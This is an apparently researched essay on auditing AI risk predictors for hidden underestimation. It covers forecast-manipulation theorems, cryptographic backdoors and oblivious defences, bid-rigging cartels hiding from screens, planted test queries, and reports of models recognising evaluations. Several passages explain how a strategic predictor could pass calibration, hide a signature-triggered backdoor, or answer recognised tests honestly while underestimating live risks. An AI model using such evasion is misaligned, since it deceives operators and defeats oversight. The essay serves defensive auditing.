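The appeal court in de Berk's case said it had not relied on statistical calculations. But after finding one or two murders proven, it treated the others as proven partly because so many incidents seemed too unlikely to be chance. De Berk was acquitted in 2010, after the medical evidence in the incident that had started the investigation was discredited.

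An auditor could make the same mistake by assuming that error rates don't vary between sound predictors or between deployments. If three harms are expected and 14 occur, the excess is about six standard deviations under that assumption, but only about three under the model that gave 1 in 49. Before setting the threshold, the auditor should allow for clustered harms and measure how much harm counts vary between sound predictors and between months. Repeating the test with a few harms added to the comparison data or reclassified would show whether the flag depends on perfect records.

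### What a flag is worth

A small p-value is not the probability that the suspect is innocent. In 1988, an epidemiologist testified that the number of cardiac arrests among patients of the American nurse Jane Bolding had about a one in 100 trillion probability of arising by chance. The judge acquitted Bolding anyway, finding that the evidence placed her at the scene but did not show a crime. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022) discusses the case and notes that there are perhaps a dozen proven murderers a year among many millions of healthcare workers. Murder and coincidence may both be improbable explanations of a cluster of deaths, so investigators need to compare their probabilities.

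The same reasoning applies to predictors. If $s$ is the share of predictors that have the bias before any test, the probability that a flag is correct is

$$\frac{s\times\text{power}}{s\times\text{power}+(1-s)\times\text{false positive rate}}.$$

Suppose 1 predictor in 1,000 has the bias and a test for it has a power of 0.9. Among a million predictors, the test flags 900 of the 1,000 biased ones. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 10,000 sound predictors, so only about 8% of flags are correct. Lowering that rate to 0.01% reduces the false positives to about 100 and raises the share of correct flags to about 90%.

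| Share of predictors with the bias | Correct flags at a 1% false positive rate | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |

Nobody knows which row is right, and the 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration. The starting share depends heavily on which bias the auditor is looking for. A general lean toward good outcomes may be common, since OptimismBench found one in most of the models it tested. Coordinated underestimation that serves a hidden aim should be far rarer if Bengio and colleagues are right, but no one has counted cases of it. A flag could therefore be good evidence of an ordinary bias but weak evidence of a hidden aim. An auditor should report the result for several starting shares.

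A stricter threshold reduces only the false flags that come from chance. Suppose 1% of sound predictors have an unnoticed change in their queries or records large enough to exceed any threshold the auditor might use. With 1 biased predictor in 1,000, only about 8% of flags will be correct, even at a nominal false positive rate of 0.01%. Repeating the test won't help much, because the same change will trigger it again. But if the auditor's checks clear nine in ten of these false flags without clearing any biased predictors, the share of correct flags rises to about 45%.

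## Predictors that adapt to the test

The calculations so far assume that the predictor's estimates don't depend on which test the auditor runs. But a developer might keep adjusting a predictor until it passes a known audit, or training might teach the predictor to give answers that score well on the audit. Economists have studied an extreme version of this problem, in which a forecaster knows exactly how the test works, and competition authorities have seen how real companies respond to their tests. Apart from some work on backdoors in machine-learning models, this research is about people and firms, so applying it to a predictor is an argument by analogy.

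### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster can easily pass the observed-minus-expected test without knowing anything about the risks. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) describes a forecaster who looks only at the running total of forecasts minus outcomes. The next forecast is 100% if the total is below zero, 0% if it is above zero, and 50% if it is zero. This keeps the total within 0.5 of zero, so after 4,800 actions $Z_{\text{OE}}$ would be 1 or −1, far from the threshold of 3.09.

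These forecasts are absurd, and a calibration test would expose them, because events with a forecast of 0% would keep happening. That test groups the forecasts by value and computes the score

$$C=\sum_p \frac{n_p}{n}\,(\rho_p-p)^2$$

where $n_p$ of the $n$ forecasts were $p$, and $\rho_p$ is the share of those events that happened. A score near zero means good calibration.

Foster and Vohra (*Asymptotic Calibration*, 1998) proved that a forecaster with no knowledge can pass this test too, but only by choosing forecasts partly at random. They treat forecasting as a game against Nature, an opponent who picks the weather. If the forecasts are predictable, Nature can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points, and the score is at least 0.25. Nature can't do this if it has to choose the weather before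 a random draw settles the forecast.

Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration: Respice, Adspice, Prospice*, give a short proof:

1. Fix the number of days, and allow only the forecasts $0, 1/k, 2/k, \ldots, 1$. Both sides then have a finite number of strategies.
2. Suppose Nature had to announce its strategy first, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster could work out the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest allowed value.
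3. Those forecasts would be correct apart from rounding, so over enough days the expected score would be at most $1/k$.
4. By the minimax theorem, moving second gives no advantage in a finite game of pure conflict if both sides can randomize. The forecaster must therefore have a random strategy that does equally well against any weather, without hearing Nature's plan.

The bound in this proof is loose. With $k=100$, it guarantees a score of 0.01, a typical gap of 10 percentage points, and only if the number of days is far above a million. That guarantee would not help a predictor pass a test that can distinguish 0.5% from 1%.

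Calibration is weak evidence of knowledge, because a forecaster can achieve it by always giving the average risk. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who says 90% for each rainy day and 10% for each dry day is miscalibrated but much more useful than one who always says 50%.

Checking calibration separately on many groups of days, as in multicalibration, makes the test harder to pass, but a predictor can still adapt to it. Lehrer's *Any Inspection is Manipulable* shows that a forecaster who knows the tests can simultaneously pass every calibration test that a computer could run, though no computer could carry out the forecasting strategy.

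### Tests that rarely flag a correct forecaster

In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni extended the result from calibration to almost any test. Suppose a test ends after a fixed number of outcomes and flags a forecaster who knows the true probabilities at most 0.1% of the time, whatever process produces the outcomes. Sandroni proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can use a randomized strategy that passes at least 99.9% of the time on every possible sequence of outcomes. The test's power to detect this uninformed forecaster is therefore no higher than its false positive rate.

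The proof uses the same game. If Nature announced its strategy, the forecaster could repeat it as a forecast, which would be correct and so would pass the test 99.9% of the time. The minimax theorem again implies that the forecaster doesn't need the announcement.

Pomatto (2021) gives a simple example in *Testable forecasts*. A forecaster assigns a probability to every possible sequence of ten yes-or-no outcomes and passes if the sequence that occurs is more likely under this forecast than under a benchmark. The forecaster picks one of the 1,024 sequences at random, declares it impossible, and slightly raises the probability of all the others. If the benchmark treats all sequences as equally likely, each of the others rises from 1/1,024 to 1/1,023. The forecaster fails only if the excluded sequence occurs, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. Requiring the forecast to beat the benchmark by a wide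 margin would defeat this strategy, but it would also fail an expert whose correct probabilities were close to the benchmark.

Olszewski and Sandroni extended the theorem to tests that can use unlimited data and raise a flag at any time, such as betting against the predictor. If the betting test has a false positive rate of 0.1%, an ignorant forecaster who knows the auditor's betting strategy can avoid a flag with probability arbitrarily close to 99.9%.

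This theorem depends on three assumptions. First, the test rarely flags a correct forecaster, whatever the true process is. Second, the auditor judges only forecasts already made, not what the forecaster would have said if events had gone differently. Third, the forecaster knows the test.

The second assumption may not hold for an AI. A weather forecaster announces one forecast a day, but an auditor with a frozen copy of a predictor can get its estimates for any hypothetical series of events. Olszewski and Sandroni's *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) shows that tests using such hypothetical forecasts can expose an ignorant forecaster. However, these tests are far from practical because they can take an extremely long time to do so.

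Keeping the test secret helps only if the forecaster also doesn't know the odds of each test being used. Otherwise, drawing a test at random is equivalent to using a single known test. When the odds are unknown, no single strategy is safe. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that for any random strategy, there is a test that flags the strategy almost every time but passes correct forecasters at least half the time.

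### Limiting what the truth can be

An auditor who already knows something about the process can do better. Suppose the auditor knows that outcomes are independent and that every action carries the same risk, but not what that risk is. A forecaster then has to give a single number, and if it gives 0.5% when the real risk is 1%, about 4,800 outcomes are usually enough to refute it. A forecaster that doesn't know the risk can't start with a middling estimate and adjust it as outcomes arrive, because the auditor can reject any forecast that doesn't keep the risk constant. Pomatto proves that a set of possible processes is testable exactly when some weighted average of them is clearly different from every process in the set. The best test compares the forecaster with an imaginary observer who starts from such an average.

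Olszewski and Sandroni object that an auditor who knew the process was this simple could estimate the risk from the data without a forecaster. Vaguer knowledge may not help, because their theorem still holds if the auditor knows only that every probability lies within some range, such as 0% to 10%. Often that is all anyone knows about a rare harm.

Other researchers relax the assumptions differently. In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2012) allow only processes that a forecaster could learn from data, and require the forecaster to name a date by which it will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction. The economist Colin Stewart lets the auditor start with beliefs about which processes are likely. Testing then generally works if the auditor accepts a small chance, judged by those beliefs, of failing a true expert.

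### Comparing two forecasters

A second forecaster can help even if the auditor knows nothing about the process that generates the outcomes. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) assumes that one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities and the other does not. The auditor compares the probabilities the two forecasters gave to the observed outcomes. According to the summary in *On Comparison Of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017), either the test identifies the informed forecaster or the two sets of forecasts were close.

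Suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the chance of rain is 90% or 10%. A forecaster who can't see the coin and always says 50% is correct given the available information, so no test of that forecaster alone should reject the forecasts. Comparing them with those of a second forecaster, who sees the coin and says 90% or 10%, shows that the first lacked useful information. The evidence favoring the informed forecaster grows by about 0.37 nats a day and reaches 1,000 to 1 after about 19 days on average.

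Underestimation takes longer to detect when the harm is rare. If an informed forecaster puts the risk at 1% and the predictor's estimate is 0.5%, the comparison is the same as the earlier bet against the predictor, so it again takes about 3,550 actions.

A predictor's forecasts can be close to an informed forecaster's on most queries and still hide a dangerous bias. Suppose the two agree on all but ten of 10,000 actions, and the informed forecaster puts the risk of those ten at 20% while the predictor puts it at 1%. Those ten actions provide only about 4.3 nats of evidence on average, a likelihood ratio of about 73 to 1, which is too little to flag the predictor at a threshold of 1,000 to 1. The same difficulty limits any search for a bias scattered over a few queries.

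The method also fails if neither forecaster is informed. Foster and Vohra's 2011 survey describes a later result by Olszewski and Sandroni that several ignorant forecasters, working independently, can each produce false forecasts that pass a comparative test. An auditor comparing two language models could face this problem if both lack the same knowledge about a new kind of attack, even if neither is adapting its forecasts to the test.

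Kavaler and Smorodinsky propose a more cautious comparison that never ranks the wrong forecaster higher when one of the two is right. To do this, it must sometimes return no verdict, and it may need an infinite record. They also describe a test by Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart that checks calibration only on occasions when the two forecasters gave a particular pair of values. An auditor could adapt this by checking how many of the actions that the predictor rated at 1% and a second model rated at 10% caused harm.

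### Tests that are too hard to compute against

Finding the random strategies in these proofs may take more computing power than anyone has. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, construct a fast test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving a very hard problem.

In one version, the outcomes are zeros and ones that may encode a large number followed by its prime factors. If they do, the auditor fails any forecaster who, after seeing the number, gave those factors a probability below some threshold, such as 1%. A forecaster with the correct probabilities fails less than 1% of the time, because failure requires an event whose true probability was below 1%. To be sure of passing, an ignorant forecaster must give at least 1% to the right factors of every number. Anyone could then factor a number by drawing guesses from those forecasts, in about 100 draws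 on average.

No publicly known method factors large numbers quickly on an ordinary computer, although a large quantum computer could do it. Fortnow and Vohra also give a version of the test that doesn't depend on factoring. To pass it, an ignorant forecaster would have to be able to solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. More generally, they prove that for any limit on a forecaster's running time, there is a somewhat slower test that no ignorant forecaster within the limit can pass.

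This is reassuring about the theory but of little use in an audit. Harms from deleted files don't encode the factors of large numbers, and a forecaster can pass an ordinary calibration test without extraordinary computing power.

### An informed predictor that shades its estimates

These theorems concern a forecaster that knows nothing and tries to look informed. They apply less directly to a predictor with a hidden aim, which would more likely be informed and give low estimates only where they serve that aim.

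The impossibility results carry over in one respect. An informed predictor can use any strategy available to an ignorant one, so passing a calibration test does not prove that it is honest. An informed predictor also has easier ways to pass. Suppose it assigns a 1% risk to each of ten actions whose real risk is 20%. Its estimates then imply 1.9 too few harms, but raising its estimates for 10,000 other actions by 0.019 percentage points each would restore the total. Neither the total nor a calibration plot would reveal the change.

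Comparing forecasters is less useful here, because the theory assumes that the better-informed forecaster reports truthfully. Suppose the predictor correctly assigns a 1% risk to 9,990 actions but also assigns 1% to ten actions whose true risk is 20%. An honest rival correctly assigns 20% to those ten but underestimates the others at 0.5%. On average, the rival gains about 4.3 nats on the ten and loses about 19.4 on the rest, so the evidence favors the predictor by more than three million to one. The comparison identifies the better-informed forecaster, but a guardrail with a 10% threshold would be safer using the rival's estimates, because only those put the ten riskiest actions above the threshold.

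Limits on computing power don't help either. An informed predictor already has the knowledge that an ignorant one would need to compute.

The auditor's best protection is to plant queries whose true risks are known. The impossibility theorems are about tests that must pass a correct forecaster whatever the truth is, and an auditor who knows the true risks of some queries doesn't need such a test. The earlier power calculations still apply if the predictor lowers its estimates on the kinds of queries the auditor has planted and can't recognize the planted ones as tests.

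### Undetectable backdoors

A developer can also hide a bias that no feasible set of planted queries will reveal. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model answer differently when the input contains a secret signal. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious developer can add a backdoor to any machine-learning model so that nobody can detect it by querying the model.

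Their construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The altered model behaves normally unless its input carries a valid signature. An auditor without the secret key has almost no chance of producing one by chance. If one input in $2^{128}$ carried a valid signature, the probability of finding one in a billion random queries would be about $3\times10^{-30}$. In a guardrail, such a backdoor could lower the risk estimate for any action whose description carried the signature and leave all other estimates unchanged.

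Access to the model's weights may not help. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a backdoor that stays hidden from an auditor who has the weights and the training data. It works for one family of simple learning methods, which use randomly chosen features of the input. The developer can use the prescribed data and training algorithm and tamper only with the random numbers.

These results depend on unproven assumptions. The result for auditors who can only ask questions assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on them too, and a proof that they exist would prove that P ≠ NP. A weakness in one signature scheme would not refute the assumption, because the developer could use another scheme. The result for auditors who have the weights depends on the more specific assumption that a problem called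 continuous learning with errors is hard.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) strengthens the case that such backdoors are possible. It confirms that one-way functions are enough for the first result, but finds a weakness in the second, because people without the key can find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the backdoor does. The paper's own construction gives the key holder a far larger advantage. "Statistically undetectable" normally means that even unlimited computing power would not reveal the difference, so the auditor could not find this backdoor by solving a hard problem.

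These proofs all assume that someone plants the backdoor deliberately, so they are most relevant to an operator who gets a predictor from a supplier they don't trust. They don't show that ordinary training produces undetectable biases. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes cryptographic backdoors from those that attackers plant by corrupting training data.

An operator may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. In *Oblivious defense in ML models* (2025), Goldwasser and three colleagues do this by never relying on the model's answer to the suspicious query itself. Suppose the log-odds of harm are a linear function $L$ of an action's recorded features, $x$. The operator picks random features $r$ and uses the fact that

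$$L(x)=L(x+r)-L(r).$$

If the real risk is 20%, $L(x)$ is −1.39, but a backdoor might change the model's direct answer to −4.60, a risk of 1%. The operator instead asks about $x+r$ and $r$ and gets, for example, 0.31 and 1.70. Their difference is the correct −1.39, because neither random-looking query contains the secret signal. Repeating this with other random features guards against the model's ordinary mistakes.

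The method works only if the true answers have a simple mathematical structure, such as being close to linear. There is no reason to expect this of the risk in a written description of an agent's plan. Rewording each query before it reaches the guardrail applies the same idea and might break a signature, but without the method's guarantee.

### How cartels respond to screens

Bid-rigging shows what real organizations do when they learn about a test. In a procurement auction, companies compete for a contract and the lowest bid usually wins. Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022) found in *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* that losing bids in Japan were rarely close to the winning one. A company that bids ¥90 million when its rivals regularly bid ¥93 million or more could bid ¥92 million and almost never lose a contract as a result. Competing companies should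 not keep missing this opportunity, whatever their costs and whatever they know about their rivals, but companies that have agreed on the winner have less reason to take it.

Kawai and Nakabayashi (2023), in *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, tested how companies react when they learn that a screen has flagged them. They studied auctions held by Japan's ministry of land and infrastructure, in which the bid with the highest ratio of quality to price wins. Under competition, chance determines which of two nearly tied bids wins, so narrow winners and narrow losers should have similar average prices. The researchers identified 242 companies whose bids did not fit this pattern and wrote to a random subset of them, explaining the test and its result.

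Afterward, the test no longer found evidence of collusion among the companies that had received letters, but it still did among the others. Prices and proposal quality hardly changed, however, which would be surprising if the companies had started to compete. Fewer of the bids were valid, and more exceeded the ministry's maximum price and so could not win. A different test found that companies that narrowly won tended to have less work on hand than those that narrowly lost, as they would if the companies were taking turns. Kawai and Nakabayashi conclude that the companies probably continued to collude and hid the evidence.

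Companies don't always respond this way. Kawai and Nakabayashi cite earlier research in which banks stopped underreporting Libor rates after the *Wall Street Journal* questioned them, and dealers on the NASDAQ stock exchange changed their quotes after press reports of possible collusion. They suggest that publicity prompted these changes, and they advise regulators to be careful about giving companies detailed evidence that is easy to hide. By analogy, a developer who sees exactly which queries led to a flag could retrain the predictor on those queries and leave the wider bias in place. An auditor who had kept a second test private might notice the remaining bias.

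### Why a test can help even if firms adapt

Chassang, Kawai and colleagues argue in *Data Driven Regulation* that a safe test can limit collusion even when companies know about it. They call a test safe if competitive bidders always pass it, whatever their costs and information. A test that competitive bidders sometimes fail could help a cartel. If it flagged sudden price cuts, for example, it would punish a company that left the cartel and started to compete. A safe test can't threaten such a company, but it does restrict the cartel to bids that pass, so it can reduce the profits the cartel can sustain but can't increase them.

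*Collusion in Public Procurement* (Chassang and Kawai, 2025) describes another pattern that is hard to explain by competition. In some Japanese auctions, companies bid again if every first bid is above a secret maximum price. The lowest bidder in the first round was also lowest in the second more than 95% of the time, even when the two lowest first bids had almost tied, but the second- and third-lowest bidders swapped places about half the time when their bids were close. To hide this pattern, a cartel would have to let the intended winner lose some second rounds, which would make its agreement harder to keep.

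Safe tests closely resemble the tests in Sandroni's theorem, since both rarely or never flag anyone honest. Sandroni showed that such tests can't reliably identify an ignorant forecaster. Chassang and colleagues don't need their tests to identify every cartel, because a test can make a cartel less profitable without detecting it.

A calibration test can keep a predictor from letting through many more harms than its estimates imply. If the predictor has to stay calibrated to pass, about 100 of every 10,000 actions that it rates at 1% will cause harm in the long run, whether it is honest, ignorant or strategic. But the test counts every harm equally, so a strategic predictor could still pass while letting through the 100 most damaging actions it can. To limit that, the auditor would have to separately test the estimates for severe harms, which have the fewest outcomes to count.

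## Running the audit and acting on a flag

An auditor who picks tests after seeing the data can usually find one that flags the predictor and another that passes it. To prevent this, the auditor should write down the whole plan before collecting any data, and then follow it in order:

1. Define the harm and set a deadline for counting it, such as "a customer permanently loses a file within 30 days of the deletion."
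2. Choose the reference, and check it on cases with known risks.
3. Choose the tests, the smallest shift worth detecting, the thresholds and the rule for combining results. These choices determine the sample size.
4. Draw queries at random from live traffic, and save each estimate as the predictor gave it.
5. Set part of the data aside without looking at it.
6. Run the tests on the rest.
7. If a test raises a flag, repeat it on the data set aside.

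Random sampling matters because convenient samples are often unrepresentative. For example, actions that users complained about include too many harms, so they would make a sound predictor look biased. The auditor can still sample dangerous kinds of action more heavily if every action has a known chance of selection. If the sample includes 1 in 10 database changes but only 1 in 100 other actions, each of the other actions should count ten times as much as a database change in an average over all traffic.

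The held-out data must not share causes with the rest. If one mistake caused 50 losses across a customer's projects, a random split would put about 25 of them in each half, and the second half would seem to confirm the first. The auditor should keep all of a customer's projects in the same half. With a 1% false positive rate in each half, the test would then flag a sound predictor in both halves in only one of 10,000 audits. But if the test has 90% power in each half, it will detect a real bias in both only 81% of the time.

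### Combining the results

Suppose a bet against the predictor multiplies its stake by 40, which is an e-value of 40. Repeating the test on the same data gives another 40. Multiplying the two gives 1,600, which is above a threshold of 1,000, although the auditor has learned nothing new. Averaging them gives 40, which is correct. Multiplying would have been correct if the second result had come from new, independent data.

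The auditor may also multiply e-values that arrive in sequence, as long as each bet was fair given everything seen before it. If the auditor doesn't know how the e-values depend on one another, they can only be averaged, according to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024). The average can give some tests more weight, but the auditor has to fix the weights in advance. The auditor should therefore average the results of an outcome test and a drift test on the same actions, but can usually multiply results from separate sets of actions.

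Averaging can delay a flag. If an auditor averages ten tests and only one detects the bias, that test needs an e-value of about 10,000 to bring the average to 1,000. In the example where a stated risk of 0.5% is really 1%, going from 1,000 to 10,000 takes about 1,200 more outcomes. *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020) notes that the average is essentially the best rule that treats all the tests alike and works however they depend on one another.

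Multiplying has a different weakness, because one low e-value can cancel several high ones. Three independent tests with e-values of 200, 30 and 0.1 have a product of only 600. Another valid rule for independent results is to multiply each pair and average the products, which here gives about 2,000. The auditor can't switch to this rule after seeing the 0.1, so the plan should specify which rule to use.

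### Planted threats at airports

Airports have long mixed test cases into real work. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button on seeing a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it was planted. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that screeners would otherwise get little feedback because real threats are so rare.

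*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analyzed 1,199,838 planted threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system planted these images in 2.9% of bags. To find out whether screeners' scores reflected real ability, the study compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item.

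But screeners found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for planted images. Planted images may be easier to spot because some look artificial. Buser and colleagues cite earlier research in which screeners considered about a third of the images unrealistic. A planted test can therefore rank screeners correctly and still overstate how many real threats they would catch.

The number of planted images needed per screener for a reliability of 0.7 also rose over time, from 93 at first to 189 in the last half-year. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores came from real differences in performance. The number probably rose because most screeners were catching nearly all the images by then, so their scores barely differed. They may have become more skilled or just more familiar with the images, and the data don't show which. An auditor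 who reuses planted queries would face the same uncertainty.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments that compared targets present in about 2% of trials with targets present in about 50%. People also raised fewer false alarms when targets were rare, because they had become more reluctant to report one. This is an increase in leniency rather than a loss of skill. Since real threats are much rarer than 2.9%, screeners may miss more of them than even a realistic planted test would suggest.

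This effect may not carry over to a language model that answers each query in a new conversation, because the conversation contains no information about how common harm has been lately. The effect might carry over if the model handles many queries in one conversation. Keeping planted queries rare also makes them less conspicuous, but it slows the audit. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, an auditor who needs 210 planted queries has to wait for about 7,200 queries in total. Some planted queries should be harmless, because hits and misses on threats, which are all the airport data recorded, can't separate leniency from lack of skill.

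### How often models recognize a test

A predictor that recognizes a planted query could give an honest estimate for that query and low estimates elsewhere, just as a screener who recognizes a planted image can press the button.

Language models are fairly good at recognizing tests when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026), a study with the UK AI Security Institute, showed 12 models transcripts of evaluations and of real use and asked which were which. The chance that a model rated a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation (its AUROC) ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest one tested from each company scored highest.

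AUROC differs from the share of tests a model recognizes, which also depends on how often the model mistakes real use for a test. Suppose the model's scores for test transcripts and real transcripts follow normal distributions with the same spread. If it mistakes 10% of real conversations for tests, an AUROC of 0.89 means it recognizes about 68% of tests, and 0.76 means about 39%. If it mistakes only 1%, the shares fall to about 28% and 9%.

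Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models notice without prompting, though this assumes that the models answered honestly. Developers also read a model's written reasoning for unprompted signs that it recognizes a test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. The earlier GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the first setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the model expressed awareness so often and there was so little time for testing.

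A model can recognize that it is being tested without saying so in its written reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the models expressed about as much awareness of being tested as earlier models did. But Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. For one long simulated conversation about emotional support, that text described the exchange as a "reward-model scoring example," although nothing in the conversation mentioned grading. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use internal activity to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7.

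Recognizing a test doesn't always change a model's behavior. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 expresses awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behavior so far. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, but it was unclear how much this affected the model's actions.

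If a sound predictor identifies a scenario as invented, it may give a low risk estimate because no real files are at stake, and so look biased. The auditor should therefore ask it to estimate the risk as if the described events were real.

These studies tested general-purpose models, often on long tasks. A short question about deleting a file may offer fewer clues. The figures are therefore a reason to expect some recognition, but they don't show how much to expect from any particular predictor.

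### What recognition costs

Suppose a predictor recognizes a share $f$ of the planted queries and answers those honestly, while its other estimates are too low by $\delta$ in log-odds. The average shift on the planted queries is then only $(1-f)\delta$. Since the sample needed depends on the square of the shift, it grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)^2}.$$

The table shows the effect for a shift of 0.3, with known risks, noise with a standard deviation of 1, 90% power and a false positive rate of 0.001.

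| Share of planted queries recognized | Average shift the auditor sees | Increase in sample | Planted queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 1 | 210 |
| 25% | 0.225 | 1.8 | 380 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 4 | 850 |
| 80% | 0.06 | 25 | 5,300 |
| 90% | 0.03 | 100 | 21,000 |

No sample is large enough to detect underestimation if the predictor recognizes every planted query, or if it overestimates the ones it recognizes by enough to offset its underestimates on the rest. These figures apply only to a test on the average. If the shift is large, a few very low estimates may stand out among the honest ones, and higher criticism or a test on the largest residual can detect them with fewer queries.

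### Tests that are harder to recognize

One remedy is to build tests from real traffic. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks by its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had the new model write that turn while another model simulated the tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, far less than in Apollo's tests, although the tasks were very different. The rate was 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When a judge model had to pick the real version from each pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

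Real conversations also carry traces of the model that took part in them. Li and colleagues found that the identity of this model explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like a real conversation seemed. Replacing up to nine of the last messages didn't remove the effect. Queries from real traffic are also harder to use for testing a predictor because nobody knows their true risk. The auditor could create a case with a known risk by changing one detail, such as stating that the backup failed, but the change might be noticeable.

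Another remedy is to save the predictor's estimates on live queries and score them once the outcomes arrive. The predictor can't single these queries out as tests, because they are its ordinary work. But in the example where a stated risk of 0.5% is really 1%, this takes about 4,800 outcomes. Planted queries take about 40 if the predictor recognizes none of them and about 1,000 if it recognizes 80%. They need a smaller sample than live queries unless the predictor recognizes more than about 91% of them. Outcomes can also take so long to arrive that the operator has already replaced the predictor.

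The auditor can also compare estimates for planted and live queries with the same recorded risk factors. A predictor that is honest only when it recognizes a test will give lower estimates on the live queries, with an average gap of $f\delta$ if it never mistakes a live query for a test. This comparison needs fewer matched pairs as recognition improves. For a shift of 0.3, it needs about 1,700 pairs if the predictor recognizes half of the planted queries and about 660 if it recognizes 80%. At 80% recognition, testing the planted queries alone would take 5,300 of them. The comparison fails if the matching is poor, because an honest predictor would produce the same gap if the planted cases were riskier in some unrecorded way.

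### Responding to a flag

Testing bodies often respond to a statistical flag by testing again under stricter conditions, as with the Chicago classrooms and the Colombian exam rooms. Airport screeners whose scores on planted images fall below a threshold often have to retrain and recertify before they return to work.

Buser and colleagues say that scores with such consequences should have a reliability of at least 0.8. In the last six months of their data, that would have required 324 images per screener, and 82% of the screeners had seen fewer. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling enough data and using a large, representative set of threats before judging any screener.

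An operator can decide in advance how strong the evidence must be for each response. The table gives one possible scheme, adapted from these practices by analogy.

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| E-value reaches 20 | Collect more data and check for innocent causes |
| E-value reaches 1,000 | Add a safety margin and repeat the test on the data set aside |
| New data confirm a similar shift on all topics | Recalibrate, then test the corrected estimates |
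| New data confirm a shift on one topic | Block that topic or send it to human reviewers while seeking the cause |
| New data confirm scattered low estimates, or the correction fails | Withdraw the predictor from decisions where a miss would be severe |

The chance that a sound predictor ever reaches an e-value of 20 is at most 5%, so that level justifies extra work but not withdrawal. Even at an e-value of 1,000, the chance that the flag is correct depends on how common the bias is. If the possible harm is serious, the operator can add a safety margin sooner, because a margin is easy to reverse. The Basel traffic-light test uses similar gradual steps.

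The auditor can set the margin at the upper end of the plausible range for the shift. With 210 planted queries and an estimated shift of 0.30, the standard error is about 0.07, and the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 0.41. Lowering the guardrail's threshold from 10% to 6.8% would cover a shift of that size, but the guardrail would also block more harmless actions.

Recalibration instead corrects the estimates, by adding the measured shift $\hat\delta$ to every log-odds:

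$$\operatorname{logit}(\hat p_i^{\,\text{new}})=\operatorname{logit}(\hat p_i)+\hat\delta.$$

Adding a constant to the log-odds of every estimate corrects a uniform shift. In the file-deletion example, adding 1.10 turns the estimate of 7.7% back into 20%. The auditor should fit the constant on one set of data and test it on another.

Recalibration doesn't repair a selective shift. Suppose 1% of estimates are too low by 3 in log-odds and the rest are right. The average shift is 0.03, so recalibration adds 0.03 to every estimate. An action with a real risk of 20% that the predictor rated at 1.2% now gets 1.3%, still far below a 10% threshold, and the estimates that were right are now slightly too high. Adding 3 to every estimate would catch the dangerous actions, but the guardrail would then block any action originally rated above 0.55%. If the low estimates all concern one topic, the operator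 can add 3 on that topic alone, but if they depend on a secret signal, the operator doesn't know which estimates to correct.

Recalibration can also fail when the predictor recognizes tests. If all its live estimates are 1.10 too low in log-odds but it answers 80% of the planted queries honestly, the auditor will measure a shift of only 0.22. After the correction, the live estimate for an action with a 20% risk will be 9.4%, and a guardrail with a 10% threshold will still allow it. The operator should therefore base the correction on live outcomes when there are enough of them.

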